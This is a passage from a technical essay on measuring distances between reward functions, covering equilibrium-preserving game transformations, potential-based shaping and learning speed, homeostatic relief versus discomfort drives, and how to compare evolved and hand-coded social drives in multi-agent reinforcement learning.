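Defection is the better choice without the bonus, but adding the bonus makes cooperation better because the player now has more to lose when its partner stops cooperating. This is consistent with the shaping theorem because the bonus is not potential shaping. It does depend on the next state, since the state in the repeated game includes a record of past moves.

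The joint-action distance distinguishes the rewards with and without the bonus, with a value of about 0.07 in the one-round game. It is therefore the safer choice for comparing social motives, unless the agents are certain to meet only once.

### Changes that preserve every equilibrium

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, worked out which changes are always safe in matrix games. The theorem covers any rule that replaces each player's payoff in each outcome with some function of that payoff. The function can be different for every player and outcome. Such a rule preserves the Nash equilibria of all games if and only if it has the form

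new payoff to player i = αᵢ × old payoff + cᵢ(the other players' actions),

where αᵢ is positive. For example, we can multiply a player's payoffs by 5, or add 10 to all its payoffs where the partner plays a particular action. The same rules, and no others, preserve best responses in all games.

The pleasure bonus has this form, but concern for the partner does not, because the amount it adds depends on the player's own action. Against a cooperator, for instance, it adds 3w for cooperating and nothing for defecting. It can still leave the outcome of a particular game unchanged, since w = 0 and w = 0.2 both lead to mutual defection.

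In *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) turned these safe changes into a distance. For each player and each combination of the others' actions, they subtract the average payoff over the player's own actions. They then divide each player's payoffs by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a point on a sphere for each player. The distance between two games is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, in radians, between each player's two points. For exact equilibria, the maximum distance is π times the square root of the number of players.

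In a game with two players and two actions each, the eight payoffs reduce to two angles, one per player. Subtracting the averages from each player's four payoffs removes two degrees of freedom, and fixing the scale removes a third, which leaves one angle. In the example, this angle comes from the same standard form as the 0.009 above. A Pearson distance D corresponds to an angle θ through D = sin(θ/2).

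Marris and colleagues also propose a coarser distance, which rescales a player's payoffs separately for each action of the partner. When each player has two actions, this distance depends only on which action is better against each of the partner's actions. It sorts all 2×2 games into 15 classes, ignoring the order of players and actions. When the two players share the same w, the two distances treat the example as follows.

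| Values of w | Equilibrium-invariant distance (maximum 4.44) | Better-response distance (maximum 6.28) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.46 | 0 | Same |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.31 | 0 | Same |
| 0.66 and 0.67 | 0.026 | 4.44 | Different |

The equilibrium-invariant distance is smallest for the only pair whose non-random equilibria differ. When it is 0, two games have the same equilibria, but a small positive value gives no such guarantee. The better-response distance detects the switch at w = 2/3, but it assigns distance 0 to w = 0.3 and w = 0.5 even though their randomised equilibria have quite different rates of cooperation. It seems sensible to report both distances for small games.

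Neither extends easily to Markov games. We could treat each deterministic policy as one action in a matrix game, but with 100 states and four actions in each state, each player would have 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies.

### What a distance for Markov games would need

A distance for Markov games should ignore scaling and shaping of each player's reward. Its definition also has to specify whose rewards change, because giving one player a new reward while its partners remain selfish is a different experiment from giving that reward to every player.

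The hardest part is that a game can have several equilibria. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. If we observe only that both hunters go for the stag, some of the rewards that fit make hunting the stag the best choice whatever the partner does, and others create equilibria the original game lacks. The fact that two sets of rewards share one observed equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that they define similar games.

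A distance could compare two reward functions by their equilibria if each had only one. Freihaut and Ramponi propose rewarding players for randomness, which they say makes the equilibrium unique, but this holds only when the weight on randomness is large enough. In the prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, one player cooperates less than 1 per cent of the time and the other over 99 per cent in one equilibrium, and the roles are swapped in another. With a weight of 0.5, only one equilibrium remains, in which both cooperate about 57 per cent of the time, but that much added randomness changes the behaviour we wanted to compare.

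Comparing whole sets of equilibria avoids choosing one, but it is computationally hard. Tewolde cites a 2008 proof by Du that deciding whether two games have the same Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as games grow. Computing a distance that is zero exactly when the equilibria match would be at least as hard, because it would also show whether they match.

A more practical idea is to measure the loss after a partner has responded. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) do this in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* for two players: a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. They judge an estimate of the follower's reward by how much the leader loses when planning with that estimate. They point out that ordinary regret does not account for how other agents react to a change of policy.

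Suppose the leader in the constructed game wants to maximise the two players' total payoff and believes the follower has w = 0.67, when w is really 0.66. The leader commits to cooperating and expects a total of 6, but the follower defects and the total is 5. If the leader had cooperated with probability just under 0.988, the follower would have cooperated too, for a total of about 5.99. The error lowers the total by almost 1, even though the two rewards are only 0.009 apart. The opposite error lowers it by only about 0.01, so this measure is not symmetric and can't be a pseudometric as it stands. The followers in Bergerault and colleagues' model randomise somewhat, which would make the jump more gradual.

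They also prove that in some games, observing a follower respond to one fixed leader policy cannot guarantee a small loss, even with unlimited observations. Their algorithm instead varies the leader's policy to get informative responses, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions.

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues called the multi-agent setting a particularly interesting direction for future work. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a distance between reward functions in general Markov games. The proposal with the most similar name is a metric on games in Ghani (2025), *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*. It builds on approximate equilibria, and Ghani suggests that the method could extend to Markov decision processes. But a game in this framework is a rule that selects actions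 for every possible payoff function, so the metric compares these rules rather than two particular reward functions.

Other recent work infers rewards from behaviour without measuring the distance between them. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers the whole set of rewards consistent with an observed equilibrium. *MA-UITD* (2026), which studies continuous social behaviour, checks whether an inferred reward makes the observed actions more likely than alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do. Two quite different rewards could both pass this test.

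For some social motives, it may be better to compare the parameter of interest directly. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer agents' altruism separately from their intrinsic rewards. They report that this lets them generate behaviour for any chosen level of altruism, even from a narrow range of demonstrations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the parameter would be w. Comparing its values is easy between two rewards of this form, but an evolved reward may have no such parameter.

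For now, the most informative approach is probably to compute the joint-action distance first, then a separate distance against each of several fixed partners. These should include partners that always cooperate, always defect or reciprocate, and partners trained on each of the two rewards. The last step is to train whole groups on each reward, with many random seeds and separate networks, and compare how often they reach each kind of outcome.

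## What the distance ignores: learning speed and relief from need

EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all ignore potential shaping. Ignoring it is harmless for a planner that has an accurate model of its world and can compute the best policy. But a creature that has to learn may die before it finds the best policy, and shaping can affect how close it gets. Two drives at distance 0 can therefore lead such a creature to behave quite differently.

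### Shaping changes where a learner starts

Many learning programs keep a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the estimate after every step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.

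*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a Q-learner with shaping behaves the same as one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the error in the Q-learning update, r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a). Raising the Q-values by Φ adds the same amount, because the max term grows by γΦ(s') and the subtracted Q(s,a) grows by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two learners' Q-values therefore stay Φ(s) apart. This gap is the same for every action in a state, so it never changes which action has the highest Q-value. The proof covers most common rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value except for an occasional random choice.

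Starting values can determine whether a learner finds a goal in a reasonable time. According to earlier work cited by Wiewiora, if the values start too low, finding the goal even once can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. High starting values encourage exploration because each action the learner tries turns out worse than its starting value, so the learner moves on to untried ones. When the values start low, the learner keeps choosing the first action that turns out better than the starting values.

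Müller and Kudenko found large effects on learning speed in recent experiments. In a 25 by 25 grid, they used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which is about the best guidance a potential can give. Agents whose Q-values started at 0.01 learned the route quickly, but those that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Adding a constant to the potential had similar effects. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill, only two of the constants they tried let agents solve the task reliably.

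### Rewards for a limited agent

A series of papers from around 2010 examined which reward function best serves a separate goal, called fitness, that comes from the agent's designer or from evolution. The agent learns from its reward and never observes its fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) placed Q-learners in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose only when the agent ate, and it could not eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

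The most direct translation of fitness into reward gives a positive amount for eating and zero otherwise. The best reward of this type did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because it lacks the extra exploration that negative rewards produce when Q-values start near zero. Yet replacing the zero with a small negative number only rescales the reward and adds a constant, so every distance described so far would be 0 between the two rewards.

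In a related experiment with food hidden in boxes, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, 2010) found that the best reward based only on eating gave 0.7 for having just eaten and −0.005 at all other times, with γ = 0.99. This is the same as a reward of 0.705 for eating and 0 otherwise, minus a constant 0.005 at every step. By the formula for constants in the first section, subtracting that constant equals shaping with Φ = −0.005/(0.99 − 1) = 0.5. By Wiewiora's theorem, it has the same effect as starting every Q-value 0.5 higher. The researchers tuned the learning rate and exploration rate separately for each reward, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences in results between rewards.

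They also ran an experiment with a planner, where such constants made no difference. A simulated bird lives in a 3 by 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird builds a model of its world from experience and, at every step, computes the best policy for that model. The model wrongly treats what the bird currently sees as the complete state of the world.

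The reward was a weighted sum of two parts. One part was 1 when the bird had just eaten. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so it rewarded the bird for doing things it had not done recently. The results are averages over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
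|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird moving at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, which made the bird search the corridors systematically even though its model was no better.

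The novelty bonus is not potential shaping, and Singh and colleagues argue that shaping could not have produced such a lasting change in behaviour. A distance that ignores shaping should therefore separate the best reward from the fitness reward, but a large distance between them would not mean that the best reward serves fitness badly.

How much a different reward helps depends on the agent's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Adding the novelty bonus helped at intermediate planning depths. At a depth of 8, enough to plan a path to the worm from anywhere, the fitness reward was already optimal. When the worm was hidden, a bird with the best reward got 0.0745 worms per step over longer lives, about 65 per cent of the 0.1153 for a bird that kept track of where the worm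 could be.

Shaping also affects planners that look only a few steps ahead. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on such a planner as adding an estimate of future reward, γᴴΦ(s_H), at the point H steps ahead where it stops looking. Suppose a reward lies five steps to the right and the planner looks two steps ahead, with γ = 0.9. Without shaping, every plan is worth 0, so the planner has no reason to prefer either direction. If the potential is minus the distance to the reward, going right adds 0.81 × (−3) = −2.43 and going left adds 0.81 × (−7) = −5.67, so the planner goes right.

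### Relief and discomfort

These effects matter for theories of motivation because some drives consist mostly of shaping. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines a drive D as a measure of how far an animal's internal state, such as its temperature or glucose level, is from an ideal set point. The reward for a step is the fall in the drive, D(s) − D(s'). Food is rewarding because it reduces hunger, and it is more rewarding when the animal is hungrier.

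The framework is still in use. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies it to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over long periods. Keramati and Gutkin left social rewards as an open problem, so treating loneliness as a homeostatic drive is only an illustration.

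If we use Φ = −D as a potential, the shaping term is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = D(s) − γD(s'). Subtracting it from the reward for relief leaves

D(s) − D(s') − [D(s) − γD(s')] = −(1 − γ)D(s').

Suppose loneliness falls from 5 to 2 and γ is 0.99. The felt reward is 5 − 2 = 3. The shaping part is 5 − 0.99 × 2 = 3.02, and the remainder is −0.01 × 2 = −0.02. A distance that ignores shaping compares only the part of the reward that corresponds to the −0.02.

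A rival theory treats loneliness as an ongoing discomfort, with reward −D(s'). The remainder of the relief reward is this discomfort multiplied by 0.01. Because the distances also ignore scale, relief and discomfort are at distance 0, even though the relief reward for this step is +3 and the discomfort reward is −2. Keramati and Gutkin proved essentially the same equivalence for optimal behaviour. The discounted sum of relief equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of later drives, so maximising relief is the same as minimising the drive over time.

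### Two learners with the same best policy

A constructed example shows how differently the two drives can affect a learner. A person's loneliness is 5 every evening. Phoning a friend lowers it to 2 and visiting one lowers it to 0, but it always returns to 5 overnight. Visiting every evening is the best policy under both theories. Both learners start with all Q-values at 0, use a learning rate of 0.1, and always choose the action with the highest Q-value. Both happen to phone on the first evening.

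| | Relief | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for phoning | +3 | −2 |
| Q-value of phoning afterwards | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 |
| Q-value of visiting, still untried | 0 | 0 |
| Choice on the second evening | Phone | Visit |

The relief learner phones every evening for the rest of its life. It learns that loneliness returns overnight, with a penalty of 3, but this penalty comes one step later and is discounted, so each day is still worth 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03. The Q-value of phoning rises towards 0.03/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.51 and never falls below 0, the Q-value of visiting.

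Occasional random choices would eventually break the relief learner's habit. If it picks at random on 5 per cent of evenings, it visits on 2.5 per cent of them. Once the Q-value of phoning has settled, the Q-value of visiting overtakes it after four visits, which take about 160 evenings on average. If the experiment lasts only 100 evenings, the learner will probably still be phoning at the end.

Wiewiora's theorem explains the difference. A relief learner with starting values of 0 is equivalent to one that receives only the remainder, −0.01 × D(s'), and starts with values of −D(s). For a loneliness of 5, that starting value is −5, which is the return from staying at 5 forever, −0.05/(1 − 0.99). Any improvement is therefore better than expected. The discomfort learner starts with values of 0, the return from never being lonely again, so anything less than complete relief is worse than expected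 and it keeps looking for something better.

Discomfort isn't always the better drive. If 20 useless hobbies were also available, the discomfort learner would try them all, while the relief learner would phone its friend.

### When the life ends

Even for an ideal planner, shaping can also change which policy is best if a run stops after N steps, because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) from the first section then depends on what the agent did.

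*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. If their potentials are 1000 and 10 and the starting state has a potential of 0, shaping changes the two rewards to 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The state with no original reward then becomes the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99 ≈ 0.10. The remedy, mentioned in the first section, is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

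For this reason, rewarding relief and penalizing discomfort can lead even a perfect planner to different choices. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a life lasts 100 steps, starts at a loneliness of 5, and can go one of two ways.

| Loneliness after each step | Discounted relief | Discounted discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 3 | −126.8 |
| 3 for 99 steps, then 0 | 2 + 0.99⁹⁹ × 3 ≈ 3.11 | −189.1 |

Under the relief theory, the planner accepts 99 worse steps to get a good ending, while under the discomfort theory it clearly prefers the steady life. Keramati and Gutkin's proof avoids this problem because it considers only paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero, which satisfies Grześ's condition. To make the theories agree for all lives, we would have to add γD(s_N) to the last relief reward. That correction is reasonable in a computer program, but it is an odd claim about people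 because it treats death as relieving whatever loneliness remained.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also make learning harder. In one grid task, Müller and Kudenko shifted the potential so far below zero that ending an episode anywhere brought a large positive shaping reward. Some agents kept returning to an ordinary cell where an earlier episode had happened to time out.

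Without discounting (γ = 1), the remainder −(1 − γ)D(s') is zero, and total relief is the starting drive minus the final one. A person whose loneliness falls from 5 to 2 and stays there for four steps gets a total relief of 3. So does a person whose loneliness rises from 5 to 9, stays there for three steps and then falls to 2, since −4 + 7 = 3. Over the four steps, the first person's loneliness adds up to 8 and the second person's to 29. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking relief keeps an animal healthy only if the animal discounts the future. When γ = 1, EPIC's canonical form of the relief reward is zero everywhere, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined.

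### A small remainder is easily lost in noise

The remainder can become too small to measure in a learned reward well before γ reaches 1. Suppose loneliness takes whole values from 0 to 5, all equally likely and independent from one step to the next. The relief reward then has a standard deviation of about 2.4. If a neural network copies it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the copy and the original is 0.999, and the Pearson distance without canonicalisation is 0.02.

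With γ = 0.99, canonicalisation reduces the real signal to −0.01 × D(s') plus a constant. This signal has a standard deviation of only 0.017, while the errors still have one of about 0.1. The correlation therefore falls to 0.017/√(0.017² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17, and the EPIC distance is about 0.65, close to the value for unrelated rewards.

This warning is fair for an ideal planner. Lowering loneliness permanently from 5 to 0 is worth only 0.05 per step once shaping is removed, so the planner could gain more by seeking out transitions where the network's errors raise its reward. But the difference between a reward of 3 and one of 3.1 would barely affect a learner early in its life. Such a learner can behave very differently under two reward functions whose distance is 0, and almost identically under two whose distance is 0.65.

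### When it is right to ignore shaping

Ignoring shaping is right if the question is what an agent ultimately pursues. Relief and discomfort both favour as little loneliness as possible, as soon as possible, so the distance between them is correctly 0. Singh and colleagues accept that, in a stable world, an agent with enough time and an algorithm sure to find the best policy would need only a simple reward for fitness. They also point out that shaping's influence fades as learning continues, whereas the intrinsic motives psychologists describe last a lifetime.

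Engineers rely on this invariance. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential from a small, cheap AI model's judgements about which of two images is closer to a goal. The judgements are often wrong, but they affect only the potential, so mistakes slow learning without changing the best policy.

A defender of the distance could argue that relief and discomfort are the same drive in learners with different expectations. Wiewiora's theorem supports this, because an observer who sees only choices cannot tell a relief learner that starts at 0 from a discomfort learner that starts at suitably lower values. This is a good reason not to treat the reward function alone as a theory of motivation. But researchers who compare two reward functions usually use both in the same learner with the same starting values, and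 the learner's behaviour over its life can then differ even if the distance is 0.

It therefore seems best to report learning curves beside the distance. The agents trained for the earlier cross-check can supply them if they all start with the same values. The curves should plot something that doesn't depend on either reward, such as average loneliness, against the number of steps. They should extend to the longest life of interest, since a learner that explores more may do worse at first and better later. If the curves differ but the distance is 0, repeating the training with several starting values can show how much the difference depends on the learner's expectations.

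Adding a Pearson distance computed without canonicalisation takes less work. If r is the correlation between loneliness before and after a step, and the spread of loneliness stays the same, the correlation between the relief and discomfort rewards is √((1 − r)/2). When successive levels are unrelated, the correlation between the rewards is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. When loneliness changes slowly, with r = 0.9, the correlation is 0.22 and the distance is 0.62. The uncanonicalised distance therefore shows that the two theories give very different rewards from moment to moment. It still misses the effect of adding a constant to the reward. Only the learning curves would show the difference between giving a hungry agent a reward of 0 and giving it −0.005.

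## Scoring an evolved reward against a coded social drive

A search can produce a reward function that leads agents to share food, and a theorist can write another to express why people share. A reward distance could measure how similar the two are, but as of late 2026 nobody seems to have published one for such a pair. The published distances mostly compare rewards for tasks, such as the maze that Gleave and colleagues used. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured the EPIC distance between a reward computed from images and one that gives 1 in goal states. Villin and Dimitrakakis study a social motive, but they score their estimates by squared error and test them only on simulated agents.

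The comparison therefore has to be built from its parts, and both sides need some preparation before a distance between them means anything.

### What searches have found

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to evolving a social drive. Its agents played one of two apple-collecting games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, which brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks greedily destroys its own supply.

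Each agent's reward was its own score in the game plus a social term from a small neural network with two hidden units. The network's inputs were all five players' recent rewards, each stored as a running total that shrank by 2.5 per cent per step. The network had 14 evolved numbers: ten input weights, two biases and two output weights. All five players in a game used the same reward network. The search selected reward networks based on the group's total earnings, and separately selected the agents' policies based on individual earnings.

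Groups without a social term ended up with a total reward of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Groups with shared reward networks did as well as agents with a hand-coded aversion to inequality. When each agent had its own network and met partners at random, the social term made no difference in Cleanup, because selection on individual reward favoured selfish networks.

A score applies only to the game in which the reward evolved, because the evolved weights differed between games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up near zero, leaving effectively one hidden unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The unit's input weights were positive, so it couldn't measure a gap between two players. This network therefore looks more like benevolence than fairness, although its groups earned as much as the inequality-averse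 ones. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, which suggests a more complicated drive.

Even one game can produce several drives. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey and predators that inherit reward weights from a parent, with mutations, and learn their behaviour from scratch. Animals that run out of energy die, and those with plenty are more likely to reproduce, without any fitness score. One weight rewards or punishes prey for seeing other prey nearby.

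The social weight became positive in most of the five runs, but in one run the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage formed larger groups, while the other had a mostly negative social weight, spent more time alone and turned away from predators more sharply. Each lineage and each run needs its own score, because averaging weights of, for example, +20 in one lineage and −20 in the other would give 0 and lead us to conclude that no social drive had evolved.

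Newer searches use language models to write rewards as code, but the ones for teams of agents don't yet address conflicts of interest. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) let a model inspect training records and test draft rewards. The final rewards raised returns by 58.2 and 52.5 per cent over the default on two layouts of Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) also improved returns in Overcooked over successive generations of reward programs, mainly by adding rewards for intermediate progress. Such rewards may act much like shaping, which the distance ignores. Since the players share a goal, an agent never has to choose between its own payoff and its partner's, so we can't learn much about social motives from these rewards.

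### What theorists have written

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999, and it is the easiest social drive to code. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give the formula for player i among N players as

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is a player's payoff and the sums run over the other players. The weight α penalises being behind, a rough model of envy, and β penalises being ahead, a rough model of guilt. With one partner, α = 1 and β = 0.6, a player with 3 units whose partner has 1 gets 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8. With the holdings reversed, it gets 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.

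The formula was written for single-round games. In longer games players earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of recent rewards instead. Guilt was more effective in Cleanup, where it got agents to do their share of the cleaning. Envy worked better in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because envious agents fined the greedy ones.

In a sweep over many values, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the best results. These values were chosen to make artificial agents cooperate and weren't fitted to human choices, which matters for any comparison with people.

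There are several competing formulas for a social drive. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) weights other agents' rewards by genetic similarity. When two players share three of their four genes, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a game in which cooperating is best for both. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others with concern for equality.

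Steven Byrnes has proposed a more ambitious account of where human social rewards come from. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a part that learns within a lifetime and a part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives and acts roughly as a reward function. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes attributes much of human social life to one hypothesised circuit, whose effect depends on whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

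| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Physiological arousal on seeing the person acts as a multiplier, so people who seem unimportant evoke less sympathy. These descriptions are not yet programs. A crude version of the left-hand column would multiply three numbers: +1 for a friend or −1 for an enemy, the level of arousal, and how good the other person seems to feel. Someone would have to choose the units and ranges of all three, so the distance would depend on those choices as well as on the theory.

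### Preparing the two rewards

Both rewards must be functions of the same states and actions. For inequity aversion in a long game, the state must include the running totals. Otherwise, what looks like the same step, such as picking an apple, would get one reward when the agent is ahead and another when it is behind. If the evolved and coded rewards use totals that fade at different rates, the state must include both sets.

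Internal variables belong in the state for the same reason. Suppose a partner's relief is worth +2 if the agent regards the partner as a friend and −2 if it regards the partner as an enemy, and the two cases are equally common. If the state leaves out how the agent regards the partner, the average reward for relief is 0 and the drive disappears from the comparison. For homeostatic drives, the state needs to include the level of hunger or loneliness. If a reward depends on a partner's hidden feelings, the comparison should also use the agent's beliefs about those feelings.

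The discount factor and the length of a time step must match too. A discount factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 per ten steps. Weights also need care, because a penalty based on a running total recurs at every step. Suppose an agent picks one apple, nobody else picks any, and the total shrinks by 2.5 per cent per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of the agent's lead is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.975) ≈ 28.8. A guilt weight of 0.05 then reduces the agent's discounted return by 1.44, more than the apple is worth. In a single round, a weight of 0.6, twelve times as large, reduces the return by only 0.6.

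We next need to separate the social part of each reward from the agent's material payoff. This is easy for the rewards of Wang and colleagues and of Hughes and colleagues, which add a social term to the game's own score. Other rewards may mix the two, so we need one definition for both the evolved reward and the coded drive, such as what remains after subtracting the agent's own payoff at full weight. Computing one distance for the social parts and another for the totals is useful because they measure different things.

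Finally, anyone making the comparison has to specify who the partners are. As the prisoner's dilemma showed, the result can depend on their policies and on whether they are learning too. Their relationship to the agent also matters whenever a drive differs for relatives, friends and enemies. For example, a score for how an agent treats others in general can't be compared with a theory of how people treat their friends.

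Payoffs also need common units. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If both cooperate, the repeat offender gets −6 and the other prisoner gets −1. If only the repeat offender defects, the payoffs are −5 and −3, so defecting gains the repeat offender 1. Envy with α = 1 subtracts the amount by which the other prisoner is better off. Mutual cooperation is then worth −6 − 5 = −11 to the repeat offender and defecting is worth −5 − 2 = −7, so the gain from defecting rises to 4. A drive meant to encourage cooperation now discourages it, although the partner has done nothing unfair.

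Demir and colleagues solve this by rescaling each player's payoffs to that player's own range, so that mutual cooperation is worth 0.67 to both. This is sensible engineering, but whether people judge fairness this way is an empirical question. Adding the rescaling to a coded drive changes the theory, so anyone who does it should report the change.

### When the drive depends on learned concepts

All of this assumes that the coded drive is a fixed function of the state, but human social drives may not be. Genes can't specify what your best friend looks like, so an innate circuit for sympathy has to connect somehow with concepts the brain learns, such as "my friend is in pain". *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* calls this the symbol grounding problem.

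Byrnes argues that people can get a reward just by thinking. If you realise an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, you feel the pleasure then, even though nothing outside your head has changed. In his account, learned predictors feed into the reward, which lets it generalise from a friend who is visibly suffering to one who is suffering far away.

A coded social drive is difficult to score with a distance because the drive changes as the concept it relies on changes. In a constructed example, an agent can help or ignore, and a drive gives it a reward of 1 for helping when a learned detector signals distress and 0 otherwise. Early in training the detector responds to any noise, and later it responds only to distress. The four situations are equally likely, and neither action affects which comes next.

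| Situation | Gain from helping, early detector | Gain from helping, late detector |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | 1 | 1 |
| Distressed but silent | 0 | 1 |
| Laughing loudly | 1 | 0 |
| Resting quietly | 0 | 0 |

With two actions and random next states, each VAL form is half the gain for helping and minus half the gain for ignoring, so we can compute the correlation directly from the gains. The products of the gains sum to 1 and their squares sum to 2 in each column, which gives a correlation of 1/2. The reward from the same line of code is now 0.5 from its earlier version, half the maximum distance. A simple reward of 1 for any helping is closer to both versions, with a correlation of 2/√(2 × 4) ≈ 0.71 and a distance of 0.38.

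Artificial agents already have drives of this kind. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) built inequality-averse agents that can't see their partners' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies that prediction to what it sees its partners do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The inequity formula is fixed, but these estimates, which it takes as input, change during training. The social term is off at first, while the prediction is poor. Later, an agent that only cleans may stop seeing rewards for apples, so the method keeps replaying old rewarding steps to stop the prediction from degrading.

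Even an accurate prediction of a partner's average reward can change the drive. Suppose an agent has 2 units and its partner has either 0 or 4, with equal chance. The predicted average is 2, so the inequity formula gives no penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, however, the average penalty across the two actual outcomes is (0.6 × 2 + 1 × 2)/2 = 1.6. In Cleanup, the agents of Mohamed and colleagues produced more than agents that saw their partners' true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much. This result favors the method, but it also means that changing the input was enough to alter what the same drive does.

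The most direct remedy is to save the detector at several points in training, treat each copy as a separate reward function, and plot the distance over time. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports a similar analysis of a learned task reward, whose EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. The coded drive's distances from its own earlier versions and from copies trained with other random seeds give a noise floor for comparing candidates.

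Another option is to add the detector's output to the state. This makes the drive a fixed function again, but the distance then measures only how each reward uses the concept, no longer whether the concept means the same thing in both. If the evolved reward has its own detector, we can swap the two detectors and recompute the distance to see how much of it comes from the concepts and how much from the formulas.

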